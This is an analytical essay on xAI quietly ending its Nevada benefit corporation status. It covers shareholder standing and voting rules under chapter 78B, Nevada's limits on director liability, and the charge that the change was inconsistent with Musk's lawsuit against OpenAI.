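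Seventy-six of the active companies had a website, and Murray read each site page by page. He tried to contact the other 24 and heard back from two, which both admitted they had not produced a report. Leaving out the 22 that did not answer would raise the rate only to about 10%. He contacted them all within a week because he thought word would otherwise spread and companies would rush to write reports.

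Murray suggested that small companies lacked money and did not know the rules. One founder told him her company had not written a report because it was still in a pilot phase without revenue, which is not a legal excuse. He also blamed weak enforcement, since most states set no specific penalty for a missing report.

These figures are old and do not include Nevada, so they cannot show how likely a Nevada company was to report in 2024. Of Murray's explanations, weak enforcement fits xAI better than ignorance of the requirement, because a company seeking $1 billion from investors could afford legal advice on chapter 78B. The chapter sets no fine for a missing report and leaves the matter to a benefit enforcement proceeding.

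### Who could have sued

A benefit enforcement proceeding can rest on any of three complaints: that the company failed to pursue its public benefit purpose, that a director or officer broke a duty under chapter 78B, or that the company failed to deliver or post its annual report. The company can bring the case itself. Otherwise, someone has to bring it on the company's behalf, and the chapter limits who may do so to:

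- a director
- a shareholder who owned at least 2% of a class or series of shares at the time of the failure
- a person or group owning at least 5% of a parent company, meaning one that owns half or more of the benefit corporation
- anyone else whom the charter or bylaws authorise

Suppose a benefit corporation has 100 million common shares and 10 million preferred shares, and fails to deliver its report on 29 April. The founder owns most of the common shares through a holding company.

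| | Holding on 29 April | Able to sue over the missing report? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's holding company | 80 million common | Yes, with 80% of the common shares |
| A friend of the founder | 6% of the holding company | Yes, as part-owner of a parent |
| A pension fund | 250,000 preferred | Yes, with 2.5% of the preferred shares |
| An early engineer | 1.5 million common | No, with 1.5% of the common shares |
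| An angel investor | 1 million common and 150,000 preferred | No, with 1% of one class and 1.5% of the other |
| An outside director | None | Yes, as a director |
| A venture fund that invests in late May | None | No, because it owned nothing at the time |
| A customer | None | No, unless the charter or bylaws say so |

The engineer owns six times as many shares as the pension fund but cannot sue, because the 2% threshold applies to each class separately. Two such engineers probably could not combine their holdings to meet it, because the 2% rule refers only to "a shareholder", while the rule for parent companies covers "a person or group of persons".

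xAI has not published a list of its shareholders from 2024, but the sums it was raising give some idea of who might have qualified. It had sold nearly $135 million of shares by early December 2023. If those were all of one class and sold at one price, an investor needed about $2.7 million of them to reach 2%. Had xAI gone on to sell the full $1 billion on the same terms, the figure would have risen to $20 million. A large venture fund could manage that easily, but few employees could.

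The $6 billion round came after 29 April, so its investors could not have sued over a report missed that day unless they already held shares then, however large their stakes became.

X's investors would have found it harder to sue. Gizmodo had reported that they would own 25% of xAI. If X itself held that stake, it could have sued, but Musk controlled X. Its investors could not have used the rule for parent companies, because that rule requires the parent to own at least half of the subsidiary. If the investors held xAI shares directly, each would have needed 2% of a class of shares.

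Even a successful plaintiff would have won little, because the company owed no damages for failing to create public benefit. The most useful result would probably have been an order to write the missing report. If the company had no justification for violating the chapter, the court could also have made it pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

### Whether a claim outlasts the status

xAI had been an ordinary corporation for 15 months when the public learned that it had given up benefit status. Chapter 78B has no express rule on whether an eligible shareholder could still have sued over events before May 2024.

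xAI could have argued that the right to sue ended with the status. The chapter defines a benefit corporation as one whose status has not ended, and a company that deletes the declaration from its charter will "cease to be subject to this chapter". A proceeding against a former benefit corporation would then have no proper defendant.

A shareholder could have replied that the breach was complete on 29 April, and that under the chapter a plaintiff must have the required holding at the time of the failure, not the lawsuit. On xAI's reading, a company could amend its charter to escape a case it was about to lose. The shareholder's reading seems more sensible, since a company that is no longer subject to a law is normally freed only from future obligations under it. But the wording allows either reading, and an investor would have had to pay lawyers to argue the point just to get a report on 2023.

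### Nevada's limits on directors' liability

A shareholder who wanted xAI's directors to pay damages personally would have faced a further obstacle in Nevada's general corporation law. The Nevada Revised Statutes presume that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis and with a view to the company's interests. The shareholder must rebut that presumption, prove a breach of duty, and prove that the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Justice Silver (2021), writing for the Nevada Supreme Court in *Guzman v. Johnson*, confirmed that this test applies to shareholders who sue directors individually. A company's charter can impose stricter liability.

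Under this test, directors who forgot the benefit report would owe no damages. Directors who knew about the deadline and ignored it might have committed a knowing violation of law, but the shareholder would still have to show what the missing report had cost the company. The test covers only damages, so it would not prevent a court from ordering the board to produce the report.

Michal Barzuza, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has criticised these rules for more than a decade. In *Market Segmentation*, Barzuza (2012) called Nevada an almost "liability-free" jurisdiction. Delaware lets companies protect directors from damages for carelessness, but Nevada also protects them from damages for disloyalty, such as profiting from a deal with the company, unless the shareholder can prove one of the three kinds of serious wrongdoing. Barzuza told the University of Virginia School of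 Law that Nevada's protection applies automatically, whereas Delaware's needs shareholder approval.

Barzuza (2026) argues in *Nevada v. Delaware* that shareholders must set out specific facts showing that directors meant to do wrong, but Nevada does not let them see board minutes, which are usually the best source of such facts. She concludes in the working paper's abstract that a case's survival depends less on its merits than on whether evidence of intent surfaces some other way, such as through a public quarrel on the board.

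In *Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article Nevada v. Delaware* (Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a group of Nevada lawyers and law professors agree that Nevada protects directors more firmly than Delaware does, but they defend this as a choice to discourage weak lawsuits. They also cite Nevada Supreme Court rulings in plaintiffs' favor. In 2011 the court upheld damages against directors for fraud, and in 2024 it let a claim of self-dealing go forward. In 2025 it let the state's insurance commissioner amend a complaint against a company's directors to allege that they had knowingly broken insurance regulations. If breaking a regulation can count as a knowing violation of law, ignoring chapter 78B presumably can too.

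Edwards and his co-signatories also found that several quotations in Barzuza's draft did not appear in the court rulings she cited. Her most prominent example, a dismissed lawsuit over executive pay, came from a federal court, and the plaintiff had expressly dropped any allegation of fraud. In *How Misinformation Is Muddying the Dexit Debate*, Edwards and Chatman acknowledge that she has since removed the false quotations, but they say the draft is still inaccurate. In *How Lax Is Nevada Corporate Law?*, an earlier critic, Dammann (2013), argued that Nevada's protections hardly exceed what companies can adopt under the American Bar Association's model corporation law.

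The cases Edwards cites show that directors of Nevada companies can lose, so it is false that the state has no liability at all. But the cases do not show how often shareholders with good claims fail because they lack documents, so that part of Barzuza's criticism stands despite the errors in her draft. It may apply less to xAI, though. According to Edwards and colleagues, publicly traded companies that keep up with their securities filings do not have to open all their books to shareholders. xAI was private, so it would have needed another exemption, such as the one Barzuza describes for companies that send shareholders a detailed annual financial statement.

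A shareholder suing over the missing report would have had little need for board minutes, because shareholders know whether they received a report. A claim that the directors had failed to consider the public would have been much harder to prove, because the evidence would have been in the minutes and in the report that the shareholder never received.

Nevada has since extended its protection to controlling shareholders through AB 239, which took effect on 30 May 2025 according to the Clark County Bar Association's *AB 239 Notable Changes to Title 7 of Nevada Revised Statutes*. The law defines a controlling shareholder as one with enough votes to elect a majority of the board. Such a shareholder's only duty now, as Barzuza describes it in *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* (2026), is not to pressure a director into serious wrongdoing in a deal that benefits the shareholder.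 The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Nevada Amends Corporate Law to Attract Incorporations* notes that the bill also proposed presuming no breach if a committee of disinterested directors had approved the deal.

AB 239 came more than a year after xAI gave up benefit status, so it played no part in that decision. It could matter more to the sale of xAI to SpaceX in February 2026, when Musk controlled both companies. If xAI's parent was still a Nevada corporation, a minority shareholder who thought the price unfair would have had very few legal grounds for a claim against Musk as its controlling shareholder.

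## How the status was ended, and who had to know

A Nevada benefit corporation gives up its status by deleting the statement in its charter that declares it a benefit corporation. It needs no particular reason and no approval from anyone outside the company. Shareholders must approve the change by the minimum status vote, which requires at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares, so even a founder with nearly all the company's votes can lose if one class or series doesn't approve.

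### From the board to the Secretary of State

Chapter 78B sets how large a vote is required and leaves the rest of the procedure to the general corporation law. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS), the board first adopts a resolution setting out the amendment and submits it to the shareholders. If they approve, an officer signs a certificate stating the text of the amendment and the shareholder vote, and the company files it with the Secretary of State. The change takes effect on filing or on a later date named in the certificate, up to 90 days afterwards. Nevada has revised parts of its general corporation law since xAI gave up the status, but *NRS 78.390* (2022) also required the board to begin by adopting a resolution and submitting it to the shareholders. Chapter 78B has not changed since the state enacted it in 2013.

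xAI was still a benefit corporation when its board took the first step, so the directors' duty to consider other interests applied to this decision too. A board that never discussed those interests would have broken the duty while getting rid of it. xAI has not disclosed what its directors discussed.

A single certificate can make several changes to a company's charter. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 78.403*, a company can also file a complete new text of its charter that leaves out the benefit declaration, and a reader would need the previous version to notice. If xAI combined the change with the creation of new shares, its shareholders would have voted on both together, and anyone who wanted the new investment but also wanted to keep the benefit status would have had to choose.

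### A worked example with three classes

The minimum status vote overrides some of the usual ways founders keep control. Shares that normally have no vote get one on this question, and shares with ten votes each count only within their own class. The required two-thirds is measured against all the votes a class could cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A charter can raise the threshold but not lower it.

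Suppose a benefit corporation has three classes of shares. The founder owns all 60 million founder shares, which carry ten votes each. Investors own 15 million preferred shares with one vote each, and employees own 12 million staff shares that normally carry no vote. On most questions, the founder casts 600 million of the 615 million votes, or about 98%.

The founder proposes to end the benefit status. One venture fund, which holds 5.1 million preferred shares, votes no, and every other investor votes yes. Employees holding 9 million staff shares vote yes, and the other employees do not reply.

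| | Votes the class can cast | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder shares | 600 million | 400 million | 600 million | Approved |
| Preferred shares | 15 million | 10 million | 9.9 million | Blocked |
| Staff shares | 12 million | 8 million | 9 million | Approved |

The amendment fails, and the company stays a benefit corporation. The fund has less than 1% of the votes on ordinary business, but it has 34% of the preferred class, and anything over a third is enough to block. The employees could have blocked it too, without anyone voting no, if the holders of slightly more than another million staff shares had failed to reply. (The table gives each staff share one vote, which is Nevada's default. Chapter 78B does not specify a number for shares that normally have none.)

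Most other charter amendments would have needed only a majority of all the votes, which the founder could have cast alone. Under the general law, a class votes separately mainly when an amendment would harm its particular rights, and even then a majority of the class is enough.

The founder still has ways around the fund. If the charter allows the company to issue more preferred shares and no contract forbids it, the company could sell 400,000 to a friendly investor. The class would grow to 15.4 million shares and the fund's stake would fall to 33.1%. The other holders would then have 10.3 million votes, just over the 10.27 million needed.

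A founder could also secure the votes in advance. Nevada lets shareholders agree in writing how they will vote, and a company can ask new investors to sign such an agreement when they buy shares. Chapter 78B stops a charter or bylaw from weakening the minimum status vote, but it has no similar rule about private agreements between shareholders. A class veto therefore gives less protection to an investor who has already promised to vote with the founder.

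### What is known about xAI's vote

Published accounts of xAI's amendment do not report the vote, what classes of shares the company had in May 2024, or who held them. The certificate should state the vote, so the figure is probably in Nevada's files, although it may be a single total not broken down by class.

Some outside investors probably approved the change. If the shares xAI had sold to investors by December 2023 were a separate class or series, the holders of two-thirds of it had to agree. Musk could have made the change without outside investors' approval only if he, or companies he controlled, held two-thirds of every class. If he did not, some investors knew about the change more than a year before the public did.

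Other shareholders may never have received a request to vote. Under Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) 78.320, shareholders can approve an action by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise. The signatures must represent the same proportion of votes that a meeting would have required, which here is two-thirds of every class. The company does not have to give anyone notice.

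Written consent was very likely sufficient, unless xAI's own charter or bylaws ruled it out. The general law, which also applies here, requires notice "in no instance" where shareholders act by written consent. A shareholder who was not notified could still object that chapter 78B entitles every class to vote, and that a right to vote means little to someone who never hears of the proposal. That objection has some force, but silence counts as a no in the two-thirds vote, so leaving a shareholder out cannot help the company reach the threshold.

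The method would have greatly affected how much warning shareholders had. For a special meeting, xAI would have had to send every voting shareholder written notice of the purpose at least ten days ahead, unless they waived it. By written consent, the whole process could have taken a day or two. The directors can also act without a meeting if they all sign. The shareholders who can vote are those on the company's books when the board adopts the resolution, unless the board chooses a slightly later date. Investors still negotiating to buy shares in the $6 billion round would have had no vote.

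### Buy-out rights on the way in but not on the way out

Taking on benefit status and giving it up require the same two-thirds vote. When an existing company becomes a benefit corporation, the Nevada Legislature's text lets shareholders who object require the company to buy their shares at market value, if they follow the procedure for dissenting shareholders. Chapter 78B gives no such right when a company ends the status.

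In Nevada's general corporate law, *NRS 92A.380* lists the events that let shareholders demand payment for their shares. The list includes mergers but not an amendment ending benefit status. A company can grant the right in such cases through its charter, its bylaws or a board resolution, but xAI is not known to have done so.

Suppose the venture fund in the example had held 4.9 million preferred shares, or slightly less than a third. It would have lost the vote to end the status and could only have kept its shares or found a buyer, which can be difficult in a private company. If the company had instead been adopting the status over the fund's objection, the fund could have made the company buy its shares, for $49 million at $10 a share.

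The difference makes sense if the purpose of a buy-out is to protect investors' money. Someone who invested in an ordinary corporation may reasonably fear lower returns once its directors have to weigh other interests, whereas removing that duty is unlikely to make the shares worth less. But some investors may have accepted a lower return, or chosen one company over another, because of the commitment to public benefit, and they lose that commitment when the status ends. Chapter 78B protects them only if they are part of a group large enough to block the vote.

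Any early xAI investors who objected to the change probably did not lose money, because new investors wanted shares and were about to buy into the company.

### The later deals with X and SpaceX

A merger, conversion or share exchange that would end the status also needs a two-thirds vote of every class. So does selling all or substantially all of the company's property outside the normal course of business, even if the company would keep the status afterwards.

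xAI dropped the status in May 2024, so its later deals with X and SpaceX did not face this hurdle. The hurdle would have been higher by then, because start-ups commonly issue a new series of preferred shares in each funding round, and every series votes separately on benefit status. If the investors in the $6 billion round received their own series, holders of just over a third of it could have blocked any deal that ended the status, however many votes Musk held. As shareholders in an ordinary corporation, the investors had only the votes that the general law, the charter and their own contracts gave them.

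How much this mattered depends on how the deals were structured. A purchase that kept X.AI Corp. as a subsidiary with its status intact would not have needed the vote unless it also transferred substantially all of the company's property. Musk's plan in May 2026 to dissolve xAI as a separate company might have needed the vote if it meant moving the whole business into SpaceX. But SpaceX owned xAI by then and could presumably have cast the votes itself.

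The sequence does not show that xAI dropped the status to prepare for these deals. The first deal came ten months later, and the funding round, another possible explanation, was much closer in time.

### What "quietly" means

MediaPost and the Future of Life Institute (2026) both wrote that xAI ended its status "quietly". That is fair in the sense that the company made no announcement, but the change was not secret. The board and the shareholders had to approve the amendment, and the certificate became a public record when xAI filed it.

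Nevada's rules on benefit status and charter amendments did not require xAI to tell anyone else, whether by notifying customers, publishing a notice or putting a statement on its website. Public companies generally have to report charter amendments to the SEC, but xAI was private. The investors about to put in $6 billion would almost certainly have read the charter, but they did not have to tell the public what was in it.

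Chapter 78B requires every share certificate of a benefit corporation to carry the sentence "This entity is a benefit corporation" conspicuously on its face, but it does not require the company to recall those certificates when the status ends. If xAI issued paper certificates in 2023, some shareholders may still have held certificates with the outdated sentence years later.

xAI also had no duty to inform Nevada's attorney general. The Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a company of this kind for drifting from its mission, but chapter 78B contains no such power.

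OpenAI's restructuring was far more public, largely because it involved a charity. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported that OpenAI's board had kept the nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California attorney general's office confirmed that it was reviewing the plan. Former employees and charities knew about the proposal early enough to petition both attorneys general. Anyone outside xAI who might have objected to its change learned of it 15 months after it happened.

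### Descriptions that stayed out of date

xAI itself was the source of some of the errors that followed. On 14 November 2024, six months after the amendment, it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a plaintiff, and the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) called it a Nevada benefit corporation. This was a verified complaint, a type in which a plaintiff swears that the facts are true. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff filed on 22 May 2025, used the same description in its caption, more than a year after the status had ended.

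xAI's board and officers must have known about the amendment, but Toberoff may not have. Lawyers often copy the description of a party from one version of a complaint to the next, so the second error may just repeat the first. That would not explain how the description got into the November complaint.

OpenAI made the same mistake in its counterclaims of 9 April 2025, which stated that xAI "is a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada" (OpenAI, 2025). The description was out of date and used Delaware's name for the form. OpenAI had a strong interest in finding faults in xAI's account of itself, and its lawyers could have checked the state's records, but they probably relied on xAI's description in the complaint they were answering.

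People outside the lawsuit also treated the status as current. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal commentary online by December 2024, asked why "AI startups like xAI" were adopting the form and whether investors were overlooking the risks.

On 5 May 2025, the Associated Press distributed a story by O'Brien and Beaty that listed Anthropic and xAI among AI companies that "have opted to incorporate as public benefit corporations". Readers would naturally have assumed that xAI still had the status, because the story was about OpenAI's plan to turn its business arm into a PBC and gave xAI as an example of a company that had already made that choice. The statement is roughly correct as history, since xAI had once chosen a similar form.

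The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index still listed the status. This may be the most telling case, because the index was partly meant to compare the legal structures of AI companies. It gave xAI's registered purpose as "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", which could have been a specific public benefit if the wording came from the charter. But the institute's later edition, which cites LASST's research, replaced that wording with the statutory phrase about a material positive impact, and is the better guide to what xAI filed.

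### How LASST found the amendment

LASST, the legal nonprofit that uncovered the change, was already involved in the dispute over OpenAI. It had helped organise Not For Private Gain, a coalition that urged the two attorneys general to protect OpenAI's charitable mission. It had also helped write a friend-of-the-court brief that Encode, an advocacy group, filed in Musk's lawsuit. LASST was therefore well placed to notice how xAI described itself in court.

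LASST says on its fundraising page that it "dug into the corporate filings of xAI" and found that the company no longer had benefit status, despite what xAI had told "at least one court and the public". LASST does not explain there how it obtained the filings. The group makes public-records requests as part of its research, but it may not have needed one here because charter documents are public in Nevada.

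The April 2023 printout from SilverFlume, the state's online portal, has columns for each filing's date, document type and amendment type, so anyone who opened the same page after May 2024 should have found a new amendment listed. They might have needed the document itself to learn what the amendment did.

CNBC published its report on the same day as LASST's. According to an extract in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*, CNBC cited records on file with Nevada's Secretary of State, so it did not rely on LASST alone.

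## The charge of inconsistency with Musk's suit against OpenAI

CNBC's August 2025 report came out while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The charge of inconsistency that followed can mean that Musk did at xAI what he accused OpenAI's leaders of doing, or that he warned about the profit motive's effect on AI safety while his own company gave up its public purpose. A separate complaint, and the easiest to check, is that he told a federal court xAI was a benefit corporation six months after it had stopped being one.

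### What Musk asked for, and when

Musk alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, won his donations by promising a nonprofit and then built a business that enriched them and Microsoft, a major investor. His November 2024 complaint made 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, which left two. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) lists them as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

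In his April 2026 *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring "as a purported public benefit corporation" and restore it as a charity. He also wanted Altman and Brockman to lose their posts and hand their OpenAI shares to the nonprofit. He put the damages at up to $134 billion and said the money should go to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

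xAI ended its benefit status between Musk's first lawsuit and his second. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, later dropped that case and started again in federal court, as Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) recounts. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the federal filing of August 2024, was the only plaintiff. xAI joined him in November, together with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and the mother of four of his children.

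| Date | Event | xAI's status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI in state court | Benefit corporation |
| By 9 May 2024 | xAI ends its benefit status | Ordinary corporation |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court | Ordinary corporation |
| 14 November 2024 | xAI joins the federal suit | Ordinary corporation |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's business arm becomes a PBC | Ordinary corporation |
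| April 2026 | Musk asks the court to undo the PBC | Ordinary corporation, owned by SpaceX |

When xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status, Musk had already accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, but OpenAI's business was not yet a public benefit corporation (PBC). His lawyers later wrote in the *Second Amended Complaint* that the original federal complaint had "merely anticipated" OpenAI's full conversion. He asked to have the PBC undone almost two years after xAI's change.

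### The reaction in August 2025

LASST, the legal nonprofit that found the charter amendment, believed that benefit status had served xAI as publicity. MediaPost stressed that the company had dropped the status while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court.

The publicity theory fits the lawsuit much better than it fits 2023, when xAI did little to advertise the status. In November 2024, *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) introduced xAI as a public benefit corporation that was suing so that AI would develop safely "for all stakeholders and society at large". That made a competitor of OpenAI sound like a guardian of the public interest. The status had ended six months earlier, so xAI got whatever publicity the description brought without having a benefit corporation's duties.

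Critics in August also linked the change to xAI's delay in publishing safety information about Grok. AI developers usually release a document with each major model, often called a system card or model card, that describes the model's abilities, limits and testing. Chapter 78B does not require a company to publish one. xAI could have kept its status and published the information just as late, although its directors would have had to consider the effect on the public. Both events may reflect how much weight the company gave to public accountability, but the loss of the status did not cause the delay in any legal sense.

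Musk did little to counter that impression at the trial. When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that xAI publishes equivalent documents, called "model cards".

### Whether xAI did what Musk accused OpenAI of doing

The broadest version of the charge has two premises and a conclusion:

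1. Musk believes that an organisation that wins support by committing itself to the public good may not later drop that commitment to make money.
2. xAI committed itself to the public good in its charter, then dropped the commitment to make money.
3. xAI therefore did what Musk condemns in OpenAI.

Nobody has shown why xAI gave up the status, so the claim that it did so "to make money" is a guess. The larger problem is that the argument attributes to Musk a much broader principle than the one he defended in court.

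Musk's own lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him on the stand why he had set up xAI as a for-profit. "You can go either way," Musk answered, according to Bloomberg, but he said a founder cannot start a nonprofit and then turn it into a for-profit. He told Savitt much the same the next day, adding that "you just can't steal a charity", according to Reuters. Under that rule xAI did nothing wrong, because it was a for-profit company before, during and after its time as a benefit corporation.

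The rule Musk gave in his testimony also reflects a real difference between donors and investors. A donor gets no shares and no financial return, only the charity's pursuit of its purpose. Musk told the jury that he had given OpenAI $38 million in cash (Fortune had reported $50 million or more in 2024). Those donations gave him no share in the company's later value. xAI's investors received shares and kept them when its benefit-corporation status ended, and every class of shares had to approve the change.

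But Musk's April 2026 notice complained of more than misused donations. It listed three things that OpenAI's leaders supposedly gained from charitable status: tax exemptions, donors' money, and "the reputational credibility of a public-benefit mission". xAI had no donors, and Nevada benefit status does not exempt a company from federal tax, but a benefit corporation can gain credibility from its declared purpose, and xAI's side described the company as one when introducing it to the court. Musk also accused OpenAI's leaders of planning their conversion secretly, and xAI made its own change without an announcement.

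The comparison therefore applies to public promises but not to property, which makes the charge of inconsistency much narrower. It would mean that Musk was willing to let his own company quietly withdraw a public commitment while he attacked OpenAI for withdrawing one when charitable money was also at stake.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts were too unspecific to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If they were right, Musk's complaint would depend more on broken assurances, which is the part that resembles what happened at xAI. But unlike xAI, OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders.

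A related argument concerns openness. Musk wanted the court to hold OpenAI to a promise of open research, but he agreed under questioning that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models, according to Piedmont Exedra. He could again reply that xAI's funders had not given money because of such a promise. That answers the legal point but does little to reconcile xAI's practice with his broader claim that openness serves humanity, which would apply to xAI's models as much as to OpenAI's.

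Musk's word "purported" creates a further difficulty for him. If he thinks a PBC is a poor substitute for a charity, he can consistently regard the loss of xAI's similar status as minor. xAI's experience even supports his argument, since it shows that a company can drop such a status without the public noticing. But if the status meant so little, it is hard to see why his complaint relied on it to describe xAI's motives.

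### Musk's earlier dealings with benefit corporations

Musk had been considering for-profit structures for OpenAI since before its launch. In a November 2015 email to Altman, published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". This structure would have placed an ordinary company beside a charity without converting the charity.

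By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed a for-profit with Musk. On 15 September, he registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which OpenAI describes as its proposed future structure. At the trial, he acknowledged telling a representative to file the paperwork for a "B-Corp", which he said turned out not to be needed. He called the 2017 talks "brainstorming".

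The talks broke down over control. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), the plan would have given Musk a majority stake and the right to fill four of 12 board seats, while Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, would have had one each. Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as more investors came in. OpenAI says it rejected his terms because they would have given him unilateral control.

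Savitt also showed the jury an email from Zilis to Sam Teller, who worked for Musk. In it, she described two ways to change OpenAI's structure, either to "roll everything into a B corp" or to pair an OpenAI company with an OpenAI nonprofit. According to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*, Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever told Zilis to file papers converting OpenAI into a for-profit, and Musk said he did not recall. His answer does not flatly contradict his admission about the 2017 filing, because creating a new company is different from converting an existing nonprofit.

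Musk told the jury that he accepted for-profit subsidiaries so long as they did not become "the main thing". A new for-profit that supported the nonprofit would have complied with that rule, but rolling everything into a benefit corporation would have broken it or come very close. Zilis's email shows that people around Musk considered the idea, but not that he chose it.

The evidence from 2017 also hurt OpenAI. Brockman wrote in his diary that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to the promise to remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. So Brockman saw a conflict between that promise and becoming a benefit corporation years before OpenAI's business arm became a PBC.

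On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered to buy the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Altman and the board swiftly rejected the $97.4 billion bid, according to *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan*. In its account of the cross-examination, Piedmont Exedra infers that Musk would have run those assets as a for-profit.

Such a sale would not have been theft under Musk's own theory, because the charity would have received the price and could have spent it on its mission. But the bid would have transferred OpenAI's research to private investors, which is hard to reconcile with his 2026 request that the court return OpenAI to work as a charity. Questions about the bid also interrupted the trial. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document, which made it possible to introduce much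 more evidence about the offer.

Musk chose, or at least accepted, a benefit form for both the 2017 company and xAI, two AI businesses he expected to lead, and he did not keep it for long in either case. This suggests that he saw the form as one workable option among several. The parallel is weak evidence of his motives in 2024, because the 2017 company never became OpenAI's new structure and its end had nothing to do with investors or lawsuits.

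### Profit, safety and xAI's public purpose

Another version of the charge rests on Musk's view of profit rather than on charity law. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". Savitt then asked whether xAI had that risk, and Musk said yes. Axios paraphrased another answer as a stronger claim, that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. The milder statement is the better guide to his view because Bloomberg quoted it directly.

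On this argument, a legal duty to consider the public should partly offset the pressure to make a profit, and xAI's directors gave up that duty when the company's benefit-corporation status ended. Musk ran the company, so by his own account of the risk, he let it become a little less safe, or at least less accountable.

Musk could reply that the status offset very little, since it left the directors free to choose the profitable course. The risk he admitted to in 2026 already existed when xAI was a benefit corporation. He also never claimed that xAI was exempt from that risk, so his testimony is consistent on this point.

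That reply is fair, but a small safeguard is worth keeping if it is little burden. Someone who thinks the profit motive makes AI more dangerous would want a reason for removing even a weak duty to consider the public, and xAI has never given one. It may have had a good reason, such as a demand from investors whose money it needed to compete.

Musk seems to have been persuaded by that kind of reasoning before. Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 to work on AI at Tesla, Musk told the staff that catching up mattered most and that it was pointless for the "sheep" to worry about safety if the "wolves" did not. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that he challenged Musk at the same meeting for planning something reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass. Both witnesses had financial reasons to favour OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with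 OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Musk's lawyers put Brockman's stake at $30 billion, and Achiam said his was worth more than $50 million.

If Musk defends xAI's form by pointing to competition, OpenAI can use the same defence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk would then have to rely on the donations to OpenAI. He could still claim that it misused charitable assets, but his claim that seeking profit makes OpenAI unsafe would also apply to xAI.

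When Musk's lawyer, Molo, argued that the jury should hear expert evidence about the risk of human extinction, Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risk. She excluded the evidence and told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety of AI. Her comment about irony concerned xAI's business, not its charter, so it would have applied equally to a benefit corporation.

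Savitt asked Musk why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue advanced AI. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk answered, and asked why he would create another. Piedmont Exedra judged this his best moment under cross-examination. His answer explains why he did not start a second charity, but not why xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status, a middle course it had already taken.

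### What Musk told the court about xAI

The most specific version of the charge depends on documents. The complaint of 14 November 2024 repeats the outdated description of xAI three times, always in the present tense. The first is on the first page. The other two are in the numbered paragraphs and use Delaware's term, one introducing xAI's reasons for suing and the other in the list of parties.

At the end of the 107-page filing, Musk declared under penalty of perjury that he had reviewed its facts and that they were "true and correct to the best of my knowledge, information, and belief". He cited his position as chief executive of xAI as one basis for his knowledge. His declaration covered the whole filing, while a similar one signed by Zilis covered only three of the claims.

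The wording also makes it harder to treat the description as hearsay. When plaintiffs are unsure of a fact, their lawyers usually write that they are "informed and believe" it to be true. Musk's complaint uses that phrase even for minor details such as where Altman lives, but not for its statements about xAI's status, which means that Musk was swearing to those statements from his own knowledge.

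Musk may still have made an honest mistake. Chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and Musk told the jury that he had read only the headline of a 2017 document about OpenAI's structure. He might have remembered the original registration and forgotten the amendment. That would be careless in a sworn statement about his own company, but under federal law a false sworn statement is perjury only if it is material and the person making it did not believe it.

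The description of xAI as a benefit corporation probably wasn't material to its claims. xAI said that OpenAI had caused it to lose investors, customers and market share, which an ordinary corporation could also have claimed. The description did affect the framing of the suit, in which xAI presented itself as suing partly on behalf of society.

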